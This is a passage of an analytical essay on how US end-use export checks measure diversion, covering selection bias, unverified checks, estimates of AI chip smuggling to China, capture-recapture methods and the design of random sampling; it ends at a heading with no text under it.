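Suppose 200 Chinese companies receive controlled American equipment. 150 are ordinary manufacturers, and three of them divert it. The other 50 also do defense work, and 15 of them divert it. Overall, 9 percent of the companies divert equipment. If China allows 40 visits a year, all to ordinary manufacturers, inspectors will on average find less than one diversion a year, and about 98 percent of their checks will be favorable.

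The 98 percent is accurate for the ordinary manufacturers but provides no information about the 50 companies with defense work. Even if all 40 visits were favorable, the other 160 companies could all be diverters, so the upper bound on the share of diverters would be 80 percent. The argument that targeting makes the unfavorable rate a ceiling doesn't apply here, because the host government did part of the selection and may prefer to show the safest sites.

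A host government ministry might refuse access to a defense contractor out of routine secrecy, without knowing whether the contractor had diverted anything. That refusal would affect the favorable rate in the same way as one meant to hide diversion.

Rationing can also go unrecorded in the ratings. Commerce can record an unverified result if inspectors ask to see a defense contractor and China refuses, but there is no check to rate if inspectors expect a refusal and don't ask. The unverified share could then fall because officials had given up on difficult sites. To detect this, a reader would need the list of sites that officials wanted to visit, including those they never requested.

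### Penalties for blocked checks

In October 2022 BIS began to put more pressure on governments that block checks. It added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies and several universities and research institutes. Organizations like these are easy to find, so the obstacle in many of the cases was probably access. Matthew Axelrod, BIS's enforcement chief, said in a statement that BIS would add parties to the list whenever a host government prevented timely checks (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List*, 2022).

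Under the new policy, if a host government's inaction prevented a check for 60 days after the request, BIS would generally start adding the company to the Unverified List. If another 60 days passed without a check, BIS would move the company to the Entity List, which imposes much tighter license requirements. For parties already on the Unverified List, the second 60 days began on October 7, 2022, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

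At the same time, BIS changed its regulations so that a government's sustained lack of cooperation could justify adding a company to the Entity List, even if the company couldn't control what its government did. An interagency committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove it. According to LexBlog, the first companies BIS listed on these grounds were nine in Russia, which it moved from the Unverified List.

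The policy can punish an honest company for its government's decision. BIS answered that goods it can't check are at greater risk of diversion, whoever is to blame. The threat of punishment also gives companies a reason to lobby their governments to allow a visit, and the 27 later removals suggest that this sometimes worked.

Access to China probably improved. BIS selected 238 exports to China and Hong Kong for verification in fiscal 2023, up from 62 the year before. But China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions in fiscal 2023, which would have made visits easier under any policy.

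BIS has continued to list Chinese parties, including five in April 2025. Access was still a constraint in March 2026, when BIS rejected its auditors' advice to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. One reason BIS gave, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, was that the number depends on the access its officers can get. BIS was not referring specifically to China.

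### Unfinished checks in the June 2026 audit

Some results from China are missing because of BIS's own failures. Of the 642 verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2020 to 2024, 99 were still open when the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed them. BIS had never conducted 23 of these and hadn't closed the other 76 on time. The auditors wrote that inspectors had carried out "most" of the 76, so the number of visits that never happened may be slightly higher than 23.

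The 23 verifications covered goods worth about $1.75 million. The auditors blamed weak supervision, not China, for the missed visits. They recommended that supervisors confirm that specialists had told the officers abroad to make the visits. BIS's case system can't alert anyone to an overdue check, so a supervisor has to look up each one by hand. Managers learned of the 99 open cases from the auditors.

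The middle assumption from the Russia-related bounds is more defensible for these 23 cases than for refusals, since a company can't make BIS forget to check it. It could still be wrong if specialists tended to put off the hardest cases. BIS responded by flagging the companies internally for extra scrutiny before they receive more American goods. That is a sensible precaution, but it means a company can attract suspicion because BIS never visited it.

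In most of the 76 late cases, someone had already made the visit but the findings had not yet been rated. BIS guidance gives specialists 10 days to submit a favorable result and five days for an unfavorable or unverified one. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for at least two years.

BIS failed to put the parties in 13 of the 76 open cases on its watch list, which implies that at least 13 of them, or 17 percent, had unfavorable or unverified results. A rate calculated from closed checks would have left these results out. The auditors did not publish ratings for the 543 closed verifications, so outsiders can't tell whether the open cases were worse than the rest.

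BIS accepted the recommendations but objected to the auditors' broader conclusion that it had not done enough to enforce export controls on China, noting that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement work. That is fair, but the auditors were right that a check can't provide assurance if nobody conducts it or acts on the result.

### When cooperation changes

Shifts in cooperation can change the published rate even if diversion stays the same. Suppose officials select 100 shipments every year, diverters take 10 of them, and completed checks are always right. In the first year, the host government blocks 40 visits without regard to guilt, including four to diverters. In the second year, it allows every visit. In the third year, eight of the 10 diverters learn to refuse visits.

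| Year | Unfavorable | Unverified | Unfavorable share of all checks | Unfavorable share of completed checks | Unfavorable and unverified combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: government blocks 40 visits | 6 | 40 | 6% | 10% | 46% |
| 2: every visit goes ahead | 10 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3: eight diverters refuse | 2 | 8 | 2% | 2.2% | 10% |

Between the first and second years, the reported unfavorable rate would rise or fall depending on how an agency counts unverified checks, and neither change would reflect a change in diversion. An agency that counts them separately, as Commerce does, would report a rise from 6 to 10 percent, while one that counts them as unfavorable, as State mostly does, would report a fall from 46 to 10 percent.

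The true rate is 10 percent every year. Leaving out the unverified checks gives that rate in the first two years but misses most of the diversion in the third. The combined rate is right in the third year but far too high in the first. Only the bounds contain the true rate every year. They are 6 to 46 percent in the first year, exactly 10 percent in the second, and 2 to 10 percent in the third. Readers could calculate these bounds if an agency published all three ratings.

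BIS's Russia-related results may reflect a cooperation effect of this kind. Between fiscal 2022 and 2023, the unverified share fell by 3.7 percentage points while the unfavorable share rose by 6.0 points. Better access could therefore explain at most about three-fifths of the increase, if the companies BIS could already visit kept admitting inspectors.

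## Estimates of diversion from other evidence

Court cases, online advertisements, customs records and captured weapons can also reveal diversion where inspectors reported none. But calculating the share of diversions that end-use checks miss would require knowing the total number of diversions, and each of these sources is incomplete too.

Researchers have put the most effort into estimating total smuggling of AI chips to China, where the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips since October 2022.

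### AI chips smuggled to China

Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Their model, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, mostly multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found about 70 vendors advertising banned chips, so the model allows for 38 to 150, and it assumes that the average vendor sells 17 to 1,000 chips a month. Near the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale, 75 vendors each selling 130 chips a month would sell 117,000 chips a year.

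Sales per vendor are the weakest part of the estimate. Grunewald and Fist collected news reports that suggested an average of only about 200 chips a year per vendor, or 15,000 for 75 vendors. They allowed for much higher sales because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips and could have missed larger operations. That is reasonable, but it makes the median depend heavily on the biggest sellers, whose volumes are hard to document.

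The same two researchers had expected far less smuggling. In a paper for CNAS (2023), they guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. They also gave even odds that a concerted smuggling effort would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate was 11 times that number. Smuggling may well have grown that fast, but the change also shows how much these estimates depend on what reporters happen to uncover.

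The most detailed estimate so far comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It measures smuggling in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its computing power relative to Nvidia's H100. Its median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

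Epoch reached this figure in two ways. First, it listed 12 alleged cases of diversion from indictments and news reports, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to allow for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it adapted the CNAS vendor model to the resale market in China and got 700,000.

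The scaling step depends on the share of smuggling that journalists and authorities detect. Epoch assumed a median of 25 percent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). Its median estimate of 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents therefore implies that about 130,000 were detected. With the same evidence, a detection rate of 10 percent would imply a total of 1.3 million, and a rate of 80 percent would imply about 160,000. Epoch gives 80 percent as the top of its range for the detection rate in the main text but 60 percent in a note.

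An analyst can't use this estimate to find out how much smuggling goes undetected, because Epoch had to assume the answer to produce it. The 25 percent also covers detection by anyone, including reporters, so it isn't specific to end-use checks.

Epoch averaged its two results, which made the combined range narrower than either result's own range. The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the two results' errors are independent. The two methods share some evidence, since five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in Epoch's list of resale reports.

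The agreement between different groups is also less reassuring than it looks, because their estimates are not fully independent. According to Epoch, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, based its 2025 smuggling estimate on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch's own resale model follows CNAS too. ChinaTalk measures computing power the same way as Epoch. The table uses Epoch's comparison of the medians, with 90 percent ranges in parentheses.

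| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90 percent of the computing power on Epoch's list of alleged diversions. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes an audit in late 2025 in which Nvidia found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips. However, two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia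 said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Megaspeed's diversion rate would be 37 percent if every chip missing after the first audit was smuggled, but near zero if Nvidia's later statement is correct. Epoch allowed for between zero and 50,000 smuggled chips. Removing Megaspeed would reduce the total on Epoch's list from 282,000 to about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

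Other evidence points to more smuggling. Grunewald cites a news report that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. The report is based on two people who know her. That is about half of Epoch's median estimate of 466,000 chips smuggled in total through 2025. It is unclear when all of the Megaspeed chips arrived, or how many of them Epoch had already counted under other cases.

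### From a number of chips to a share

Epoch estimates that the smuggled chips make up roughly 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. But most of the world's total is in the United States, so it isn't among the exports that could be diverted.

A more relevant comparison is with all AI chips installed outside the United States. Epoch AI's *Changelog* puts 1 million H100-equivalents at about 5 percent of the world total, so the total is about 20 million. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, which leaves about 5.6 million H100-equivalents elsewhere. The estimated 660,000 smuggled are 12 percent of that, and Epoch's range gives 5 to 29 percent. Excluding chips that China made itself or bought legally would raise the central figure to about 15 percent, if Epoch's total for China includes the smuggled ones.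 These shares are rough, partly because the 72 percent may cover a longer period than the smuggling estimate.

The gap between the 12 percent and Commerce's 5.6 percent unfavorable rate for Russia-related checks does not show that inspectors miss half of all diversion. Those checks were targeted and concerned different goods going to a different country, and not every unfavorable rating means diversion.

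Even if the checks covered only AI chips, the unfavorable rate would measure the share of checks that failed rather than the share of chips diverted. If one of 100 foreign buyers bought 12 percent of the chips and smuggled them all to China, inspectors who visited every buyer and made no mistakes would report an unfavorable rate of 1 percent. Two companies dominate Epoch's list, so the real difference between the two percentages could be about as large.

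Some of the chips may also be missing from the records that BIS uses to choose end-use checks. A server that goes directly from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia doesn't appear in US export statistics, although US controls can still apply to it.

### Gaps in trade statistics

Two countries that trade with each other should record roughly the same shipments, one as exports and the other as imports. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two sets of records for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

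Smuggling could explain why China's figure is higher. A smuggler has to hide the shipment from Malaysian officials, who may stop it, but has less reason to hide it in China, where selling the chips is legal. At the price per unit of computing power that Epoch used for the Super Micro servers, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or a little over a quarter of Epoch's median estimate.

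But the gap can also have innocent causes. The two countries may credit a shipment to different places when it passes through a third country, and import values often include freight and insurance. The customs categories are also broad; Tom's Hardware noted in an article on Taiwan's exports to Malaysia that the codes alone can't separate AI servers from cheap laptops. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, as Juniewicz's title puts it, but some of it could be ordinary equipment.

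False declarations can hide smuggling from this method. In October 2026, Malaysia reported intercepting $12.2 million of AI servers declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). If the shipment had gone through under that label in both countries, it wouldn't have added to the gap in server trade.

Individual shipments provide more specific evidence than a gap between national totals. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the gap that Juniewicz found. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so it missed shipments with vague or false descriptions. It said its findings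 "almost certainly understate the true volume".

Trade data showed a similar pattern for Russia. Grunewald and Fist cite an analysis by the newspaper Nikkei Asia, which found that shipments of US chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022. They also cite a Senate staff report reporting that Armenia, Georgia and Kazakhstan imported much more from American chip companies after the invasion of Ukraine.

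An elevenfold rise after the new sanctions is strong evidence that goods were being rerouted, but it doesn't show what share of US chip exports was diverted. To estimate that share, an analyst would need the value of all comparable exports. The analyst would also have to distinguish between chips exported from the United States and American-brand chips made elsewhere, and exclude goods shipped before controls applied to them.

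### Components in Russian weapons

Ukrainian soldiers have captured or recovered Russian military equipment, and researchers have taken it apart to identify the electronics. According to Grunewald and Fist, this work uncovered large-scale chip smuggling in support of Russia's war. Nobody has a comparable supply of equipment from China, which is one reason estimates for AI chips depend so much on market reports and allegations.

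A part recovered from a Russian missile must have reached a Russian arms factory, but it may have got there without a violation of export controls. The factory may have bought the part before the United States restricted it, or taken it out of a household appliance. The equipment that soldiers recover also isn't a random sample of Russian weapons.

Counts of these parts measure Russia's dependence on foreign electronics, not the rate of diversion. Suppose 40 of the 60 chips in a drone, or 67 percent, are American, and the manufacturers sold 10 million such chips abroad. The drone would look the same whether 10,000 of those chips ended up in Russian drones, a diversion rate of 0.1 percent, or a million did, a rate of 10 percent.

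Recovered parts could in principle help measure the sensitivity of end-use checks, because their real destination is known. If researchers could trace each part to a particular export, BIS could look up whether it had checked that export and what rating it gave. But few of the exports would have been checked. BIS checked about one in 14,600 exports to China and Hong Kong. At that rate, if diverted shipments were 100 times as likely as the average export to be selected, researchers would need to trace about 146 of them to expect to find one that BIS had selected. They would need several thousand to estimate sensitivity with any precision.

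### Incidents involving foreign governments

GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) examined the Defense Department's own list of possible violations. As of February 2025, the list contained 158 incidents, most of them reported to the State Department between 2019 and 2024. The audit covers government-to-government transfers, which Defense monitors through Golden Sentry, so the incidents can't be used to estimate what Blue Lantern or Commerce missed in commercial exports.

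The government learned of some incidents without an inspection. It learned of 12 through news or social media, 15 from foreign governments that reported them themselves, and 2 from intelligence. State Department officials said they mainly learn of possible violations through monitoring by Defense Department staff at embassies, but GAO didn't publish a number for incidents found that way.

The list alone is not enough to calculate a meaningful incident rate. An incident might be the loss of some night vision devices or the transfer of a vehicle to a terrorist group. More than 100 countries have received American arms and services, and transfers in fiscal 2024 alone were worth $117.9 billion, but dividing the 158 incidents by either number would not give a meaningful rate. That would require at least a count of items or inspections and a consistent rule for what to report.

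Officials in four countries told GAO that if they found a problem such as a missing lock, they might try to fix it with the host government before reporting it. Another official said that staff might not report badly stored night vision devices, to avoid harming relations. A country may have many recorded incidents because officials there are candid, or none because inspectors can't reach some sites.

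The 158 incidents on the list aren't all confirmed violations either. For 76 of them, the list had no information on the status or findings of State's investigation. State concluded that at least one incident, a transfer of military vehicles within a foreign government, was not a violation. State has reported three violations to Congress since 2019, but could not show that it had decided whether most of the other incidents met the legal criteria for reporting. GAO also found three incidents that State knew about but that were missing from the list.

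### Estimating the total from two lists

When two sources each find some of the same cases, the overlap can suggest how many cases both of them missed. This method is called capture–recapture, because biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see how many fish in a second catch have marks. If the first source finds n₁ cases, the second finds n₂, and m cases appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

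N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose inspectors find 40 diversions in a year, journalists find 30, and 12 are on both lists. The inspectors found 12 of the journalists' 30 cases, or 40 percent. If they also found 40 percent of all diversions, there were 100 in total. The two lists contain 58 different cases, so 42 diversions would be on neither list.

The calculation assumes that appearing on one list doesn't change a case's chance of appearing on the other. Suppose there really are 100 diversions, but the journalists get 16 of their 30 cases by following up the inspectors' announcements. They find the other 14 independently, and on average four of those are also on the inspectors' list. The overlap is now 20, and the estimate falls to 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two lists contain 50 different cases, so the estimate implies that 10 diversions are on neither list, when the true number is 50.

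Defense gives State access to its list of incidents, and officials from the two departments meet regularly to discuss them. If State kept a separate list of 100 incidents and 97 were also on the Defense list, the formula would give an estimated total of 163. The lists would look almost complete, but only because officials had told each other about the same cases.

Sources can also overlap too little. If inspectors mostly visit Europe while journalists investigate sellers in Shenzhen, they may have only three cases in common. If the inspectors found 40 cases and the journalists found 30, the estimate would then be 400, regardless of the true number of diversions.

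Epoch didn't use this method, but applying it to Epoch's data shows how much the estimate can depend on an unknown overlap. Epoch's resale reports with specific volumes add up to about 53,000 H100-equivalents, of which about 9,200 belong to cases that are also on the diversion list. Applying the formula to computing power instead of a count of cases gives 282,000 × 53,000 / 9,200, or about 1.6 million. The other 44,000 come from a Financial Times report on chips sold in mid-2025, and Epoch couldn't tell how many of those came from the alleged Super Micro scheme. If all of them did, the overlap would be complete and the estimate would be 282,000. Neither estimate is reliable, because the known overlap consists of cases where the same evidence covered both diversion and resale.

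Better matching can't account for diversions hidden so well that neither inspectors nor journalists could find them. Suppose there were another 300 of these in the first example. Both lists and their overlap of 12 would stay the same, so the formula would still give 100, although the true total would be 400. A third list could help analysts detect and correct for sources that inform each other, but it wouldn't reveal the 300 unless its source had some chance of finding them.

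## Designing checks that measure prevalence

*Nonproliferation* (2004), GAO's report on end-use checks for cruise missile and drone technology, recommended checking a sample of exports to find out how many buyers were breaking the rules. GAO finished it in January 2004, the same month as its study of countries of concern.

State issued 786 licenses for this technology from fiscal 1998 to 2002. It checked four after shipment and rated three unfavorable, because a company had made inappropriate declarations about the end use or the end user couldn't confirm ordering or receiving the items. Commerce issued 2,490 licenses for related dual-use goods. Its headquarters teams checked 24 and rated one unfavorable.

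The unfavorable rates were therefore 75 percent for State and 4 percent for Commerce. If the departments had picked these licenses at random, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be about 19 to 99 percent and 0.1 to 21 percent. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95 percent of random samples. They account only for chance, and there is no sign that either department selected at random, so the true rates could lie outside them. We also can't assume that Commerce chose the riskiest cases. GAO found 20 licenses that met Commerce's written criteria for a check. Commerce had selected two, and its officials couldn't explain why they had passed over the other 18.

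GAO concluded that the extent of the compliance problem was "unknown". It recommended that State, Commerce and Defense each assess compliance comprehensively, including visits to a sample of licensed exports. Defense replied that a comprehensive review would cost too much and was unlikely to produce better results than a random sample. GAO then changed its recommendation to allow sampling, as long as the sample gave each department high confidence about the extent of compliance.

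State refused, saying that nothing in GAO's draft showed misuse or diversion that would justify such an extensive effort. This argument is weak because State had checked only four exports after shipment and could hardly have found much diversion that way. State's objection that GAO ignored what licensing staff already knew about regular buyers was stronger. But 129 of the 786 licenses were for countries such as Egypt, Israel and India, which did not belong to the main international agreement on missile exports, and State had made pre-license checks on only six of the 786.

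Commerce reviewed 34 post-shipment verifications from June 2004 to June 2006, and GAO later reported that the results were "largely favorable". The sample wasn't random, because the checks covered items that Commerce's engineers had identified as needing the most attention. If the engineers were right about the risks, the result is reassuring about the less sensitive items too. But with only 34 checks, the true unfavorable rate could have been as high as 8 percent even if Commerce had picked them at random and all had been favorable. State gave GAO no evidence that it had increased its checks on this technology.

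### Sample size

When officials choose at random which exports to check, the checked exports differ from the unchecked ones only by chance. The results then apply to the whole population, with an error that shrinks as the number of checks grows.

The simplest case is a sample in which inspectors find no diversion. If the prevalence is p, the chance that n random checks all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

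(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 300 random checks find no diversion, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the diversion rate is about 1 percent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, where 3 approximates the negative natural logarithm of 0.05.

To estimate a prevalence that isn't zero, an analyst has to choose a margin of error, m. For a 95 percent confidence interval, the required number of checks is about:

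n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

If the prevalence is around 5 percent and the margin is 2 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456.

Both formulas assume that inspectors never make mistakes. If they catch only half of the diversions they visit, a prevalence of p produces unfavorable results at a rate of p/2, and the limit after a clean sample doubles to 6/n. Measuring a 5 percent prevalence to within 2 points would then take about 940 checks, and the analyst would have to know that sensitivity was 0.5, but nobody has measured it. With a specificity of 98 percent, 456 random checks would also produce about nine unfavorable results even without any diversion.

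The table applies these formulas to the 1,840 checks in the Bureau of Industry and Security's annual report for fiscal 2025.

| Share of checks chosen at random | Random checks | Upper limit if none finds diversion | Same limit if sensitivity is 0.5 | Margin of error if prevalence is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92 | 3.3% | 6.5% | ±4.5 points |
| 10% | 184 | 1.6% | 3.3% | ±3.1 points |
| 25% | 460 | 0.7% | 1.3% | ±2.0 points |
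| 100% | 1,840 | 0.2% | 0.3% | ±1.0 point |

A 5 percent share would be too small for a useful one-year estimate. Over five years it would add up to 460 checks, enough to measure average prevalence to within 2 points. But a five-year average would hide a sudden rise in diversion, such as one after new sanctions.

BIS couldn't expect to estimate prevalence separately for many countries. It completed checks in 73 countries in 2025, and measuring a 5 percent prevalence to within 2 points in each country would take about 33,000 checks in total. Estimating prevalence for a few large groups of countries, such as those that often re-export to Russia, would be more realistic.

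Neither formula includes the population size because it makes little difference unless officials check a large share of the population. A random sample of 460 has almost the same margin of error whether it comes from 20,000 shipments or 2 million.

### Mixing targeted and random checks

BIS could keep targeting most of its checks at the shipments that worry it most and measure prevalence by choosing the rest at random within risk groups, such as high-risk and ordinary shipments. The random checks need a sampling frame, the list from which officials draw the sample. For post-shipment verifications, the frame could be all shipments of certain controlled goods to certain countries in the past year.

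Inspectors would visit some groups more often than others, so an analyst has to weight the results. If a shipment had a 1 in 80 chance of selection, it stands for 80 shipments. In general, each result gets a weight of 1/π, where π is the shipment's chance of selection. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. The estimated number of diversions, D, is the sum of the weights of all checks that found one:

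D = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 if check i found a diversion and 0 if it didn't. Dividing D by the number of shipments in the frame gives the estimated prevalence. To estimate the share of value diverted instead, an analyst would replace the 1 with the value of the diverted goods and divide by the total value of the shipments.

In this example, officials can check 500 of 10,000 shipments. They first pick 300 shipments on specific suspicions. The results for these 300 are not extrapolated to other shipments, because officials were certain to check them. Officials then draw 100 shipments at random from the rest of the high-risk group and 100 from the ordinary group. For simplicity, the checks are always right.

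| Group | Shipments | Checks | Diversions found | Weight | Estimated diversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific suspicion | 300 | 300 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Other high-risk | 1,700 | 100 | 10 | 17 | 170 |
| Ordinary | 8,000 | 100 | 2 | 80 | 160 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 72 | | 390 |

The estimated prevalence is 3.9 percent. Without weights, the rate would be 72/500, or 14.4 percent, nearly four times as high. The design also provides the baseline needed to calculate targeting lift. Officials found diversion in 20 percent of the shipments they suspected, about five times the estimated prevalence, so their suspicions were very useful for targeting checks.

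The estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.5 to 6.3 percent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the ordinary group, where finding one more diversion would raise the estimate by 0.8 percentage points. Officials could narrow the interval by moving some random checks from the high-risk group to the ordinary one, although they would probably find fewer diversions.

Weighting can't make up for visits that never happen. If inspectors couldn't complete five of the 100 ordinary checks, those five would represent 400 shipments. The estimate could then be anywhere from 3.9 to 7.9 percent, before any allowance for chance. If a government closes a site to inspectors, the site can't be checked, so weighting can't account for it.

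Officials would also have to check the shipments that were drawn. If a specialist replaced an inconvenient shipment with one near the embassy, the chances of selection would no longer be known and the weights would be wrong. BIS could guard against this by recording the full list of shipments and the draw before anyone arranges a visit.

### The computer-verification law

The 1997 law on high-performance computers required Commerce to check every covered machine instead of a sample. It covered machines above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), whether or not the export had a license. Inspectors had to find each machine, note its serial number, and ask whether anyone could use it remotely. They also looked for signs of military ownership or weapons work.

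If Commerce had completed every check, there would have been no sampling error. But it completed only 104 of the 390 checks in the first year, so although all 104 results were favorable, the share of diverted computers could have been as high as 73 percent. If Commerce had instead checked every computer in a random sample of 104 and all the results had been favorable, the upper limit would have been about 3 percent.

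Random selection wouldn't have given inspectors access to China. Among the 199 computers sent elsewhere, Commerce checked 21 of 33 in Russia, 42 of 82 in Israel and only 2 of 11 in Egypt. It did not choose the 103 computers it checked outside China at random. If it had, and if inspectors never missed a diversion, the favorable results would have made it unlikely that more than four of the 199 had been diverted. The 103 did not include the two computers that a distributor had apparently sold to a military user.

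The law also shows that a fixed technical threshold can make full verification impractical. Commerce told GAO in 1999 that it would soon be unable to check every covered computer because machines were getting faster and cheaper, but it gave no analysis of when. By October 2004, exporters had to file post-shipment reports only on licensed computers above 190,000 MTOPS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. That was 95 times the original law's threshold for checks. A random sample could have stayed the same size even as the number of covered computers grew.

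### Random tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has much more experience with random checks. The random audits in its National Research Program are a small addition to its targeted work. The sample for tax year 2021 had about 4,000 returns, while the IRS conducted 626,204 audits of all kinds in fiscal 2022, according to Fox News' *Republicans say releasing Trump's tax returns is 'opening Pandora's box'*.

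The program sampled about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 and between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2006 to 2015, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). In 2006 the IRS began combining three years of results, which let it reduce the annual sample without losing statistical confidence. It cut the sample to 3,400 for 2016 to save money.

For tax year 2021, the IRS divided the sample much as in the example above. It chose 1,500 returns in a random draw that gave every return some chance of selection, and another 2,500 that were more likely to have a large tax change after an audit. Artificial intelligence models predicted each return's risk and helped sort the returns into groups before the draw.

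The program used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for lower-income workers, but the new, smaller sample has included fewer than 500. With one-fifth as many returns, the margin of error for that group is more than twice as large. *Combining Operational and NRP data with Statistical Controls for Bias* (Roy, Collins and colleagues, 2022) explored adding results from ordinary audits to the program's data while correcting for how the IRS chose those audits. BIS might eventually do something similar, but it would first need some random checks to estimate the correction.

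The IRS also had to estimate how much its examiners missed, because random selection doesn't measure that. Examiners found underreporting by individuals that implied a tax gap of $145 billion a year for 2014 to 2016. The IRS raised this to $278 billion to account for underreporting they missed, which implies that examiners detected about 52 percent of the total. It based the adjustment on differences between examiners who had audited similar items. If one examiner consistently found more than the others, the IRS inferred that the others had missed something, and it estimated what a hypothetical best examiner would have found.

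As GAO noted, the method can underestimate or overestimate evasion. It can't account for evasion that every examiner misses, and it may count an examiner's false alarms as real evasion. In one pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million and generally identified different potential problems than the program's usual examiners did. The usual examiners might therefore all miss the same kinds of evasion, which the adjustment wouldn't reveal.

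BIS could compare its Export Control Officers in the same way. If one officer found problems in 8 percent of random checks and another found them in 2 percent of similar ones, the second officer might be missing diversions, or the first might be too suspicious. But with 92 random checks a year, 11 officers would do only about eight each, so it would take many years to distinguish real differences between officers from chance. Sending a second, better-equipped team to some of the sites an officer had just rated favorable would be quicker.

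Even with these limits, the IRS can estimate total noncompliance, which BIS can't. For tax year 2022, the IRS projected a $696 billion gap between taxes owed and taxes paid on time. Such projections depend on old audits, though. The IRS did not publish its estimates for 2014 to 2016 until October 2022, because it had to select returns, finish the audits and check the data.

### The dispute over how many checks are enough

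In May 2026, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published an audit of Russia-related checks with six recommendations. The sixth was that BIS determine the "appropriate number" of high-risk shipments to check, enough to effectively reduce the risk of noncompliance.

BIS refused, saying that the work depended on the administration's changing priorities and on officers' access, and that an arbitrary target would push staff to rush their checks. The auditors replied that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan. They added that Congress had recently provided money to hire more Export Control Officers, and asked BIS to reconsider.

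Both sides had a point, but neither said what the checks were supposed to achieve. The number needed to measure prevalence can be calculated from the margin of error BIS will accept. The number needed to reduce noncompliance is much harder to calculate, because BIS would have to know how common diversion is, how many diversions each additional check would catch, and how many buyers it would deter. Without a random sample, BIS can't determine even how common diversion is, so a figure for the "appropriate number" would be partly a guess.

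BIS's worry about rushed checks is reasonable, since a target can lead officers to choose easy visits. But this is a better reason to set a small target for thorough random checks than to set no target. BIS could count only visits in which the officer confirmed the identity of the goods and filed the evidence.

The auditors and BIS also disagreed about which exports to count in the denominator. The auditors wrote that checking less than 1 percent of exports "does not provide assurance" that the checks are reducing the threat. When BIS objected to counting exports that it doesn't control or that pose little risk, the auditors answered that BIS still needed a better way to find the high-risk shipments.

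BIS was right that total exports are the wrong denominator for this purpose. A better one would count only shipments of the goods Russia most wants, and only to countries that could re-export them to Russia. BIS and its allies listed 38 types of these goods in July 2023 and expanded the list to 50 by February 2024. If BIS published the number of shipments of these goods by destination, outsiders could calculate a meaningful coverage rate, and BIS would have most of what it needs for a sampling frame.

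Even with a better denominator, coverage would be a poor measure of how much the checks reveal. A random sample of 460 could measure prevalence well while covering far less than 1 percent of shipments. If BIS checked 10 percent of shipments by an undocumented method, it could still be badly wrong about the rest. Coverage matters more for deterrence, since a diverter cares about the chance of a visit.

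### Objections to random checks

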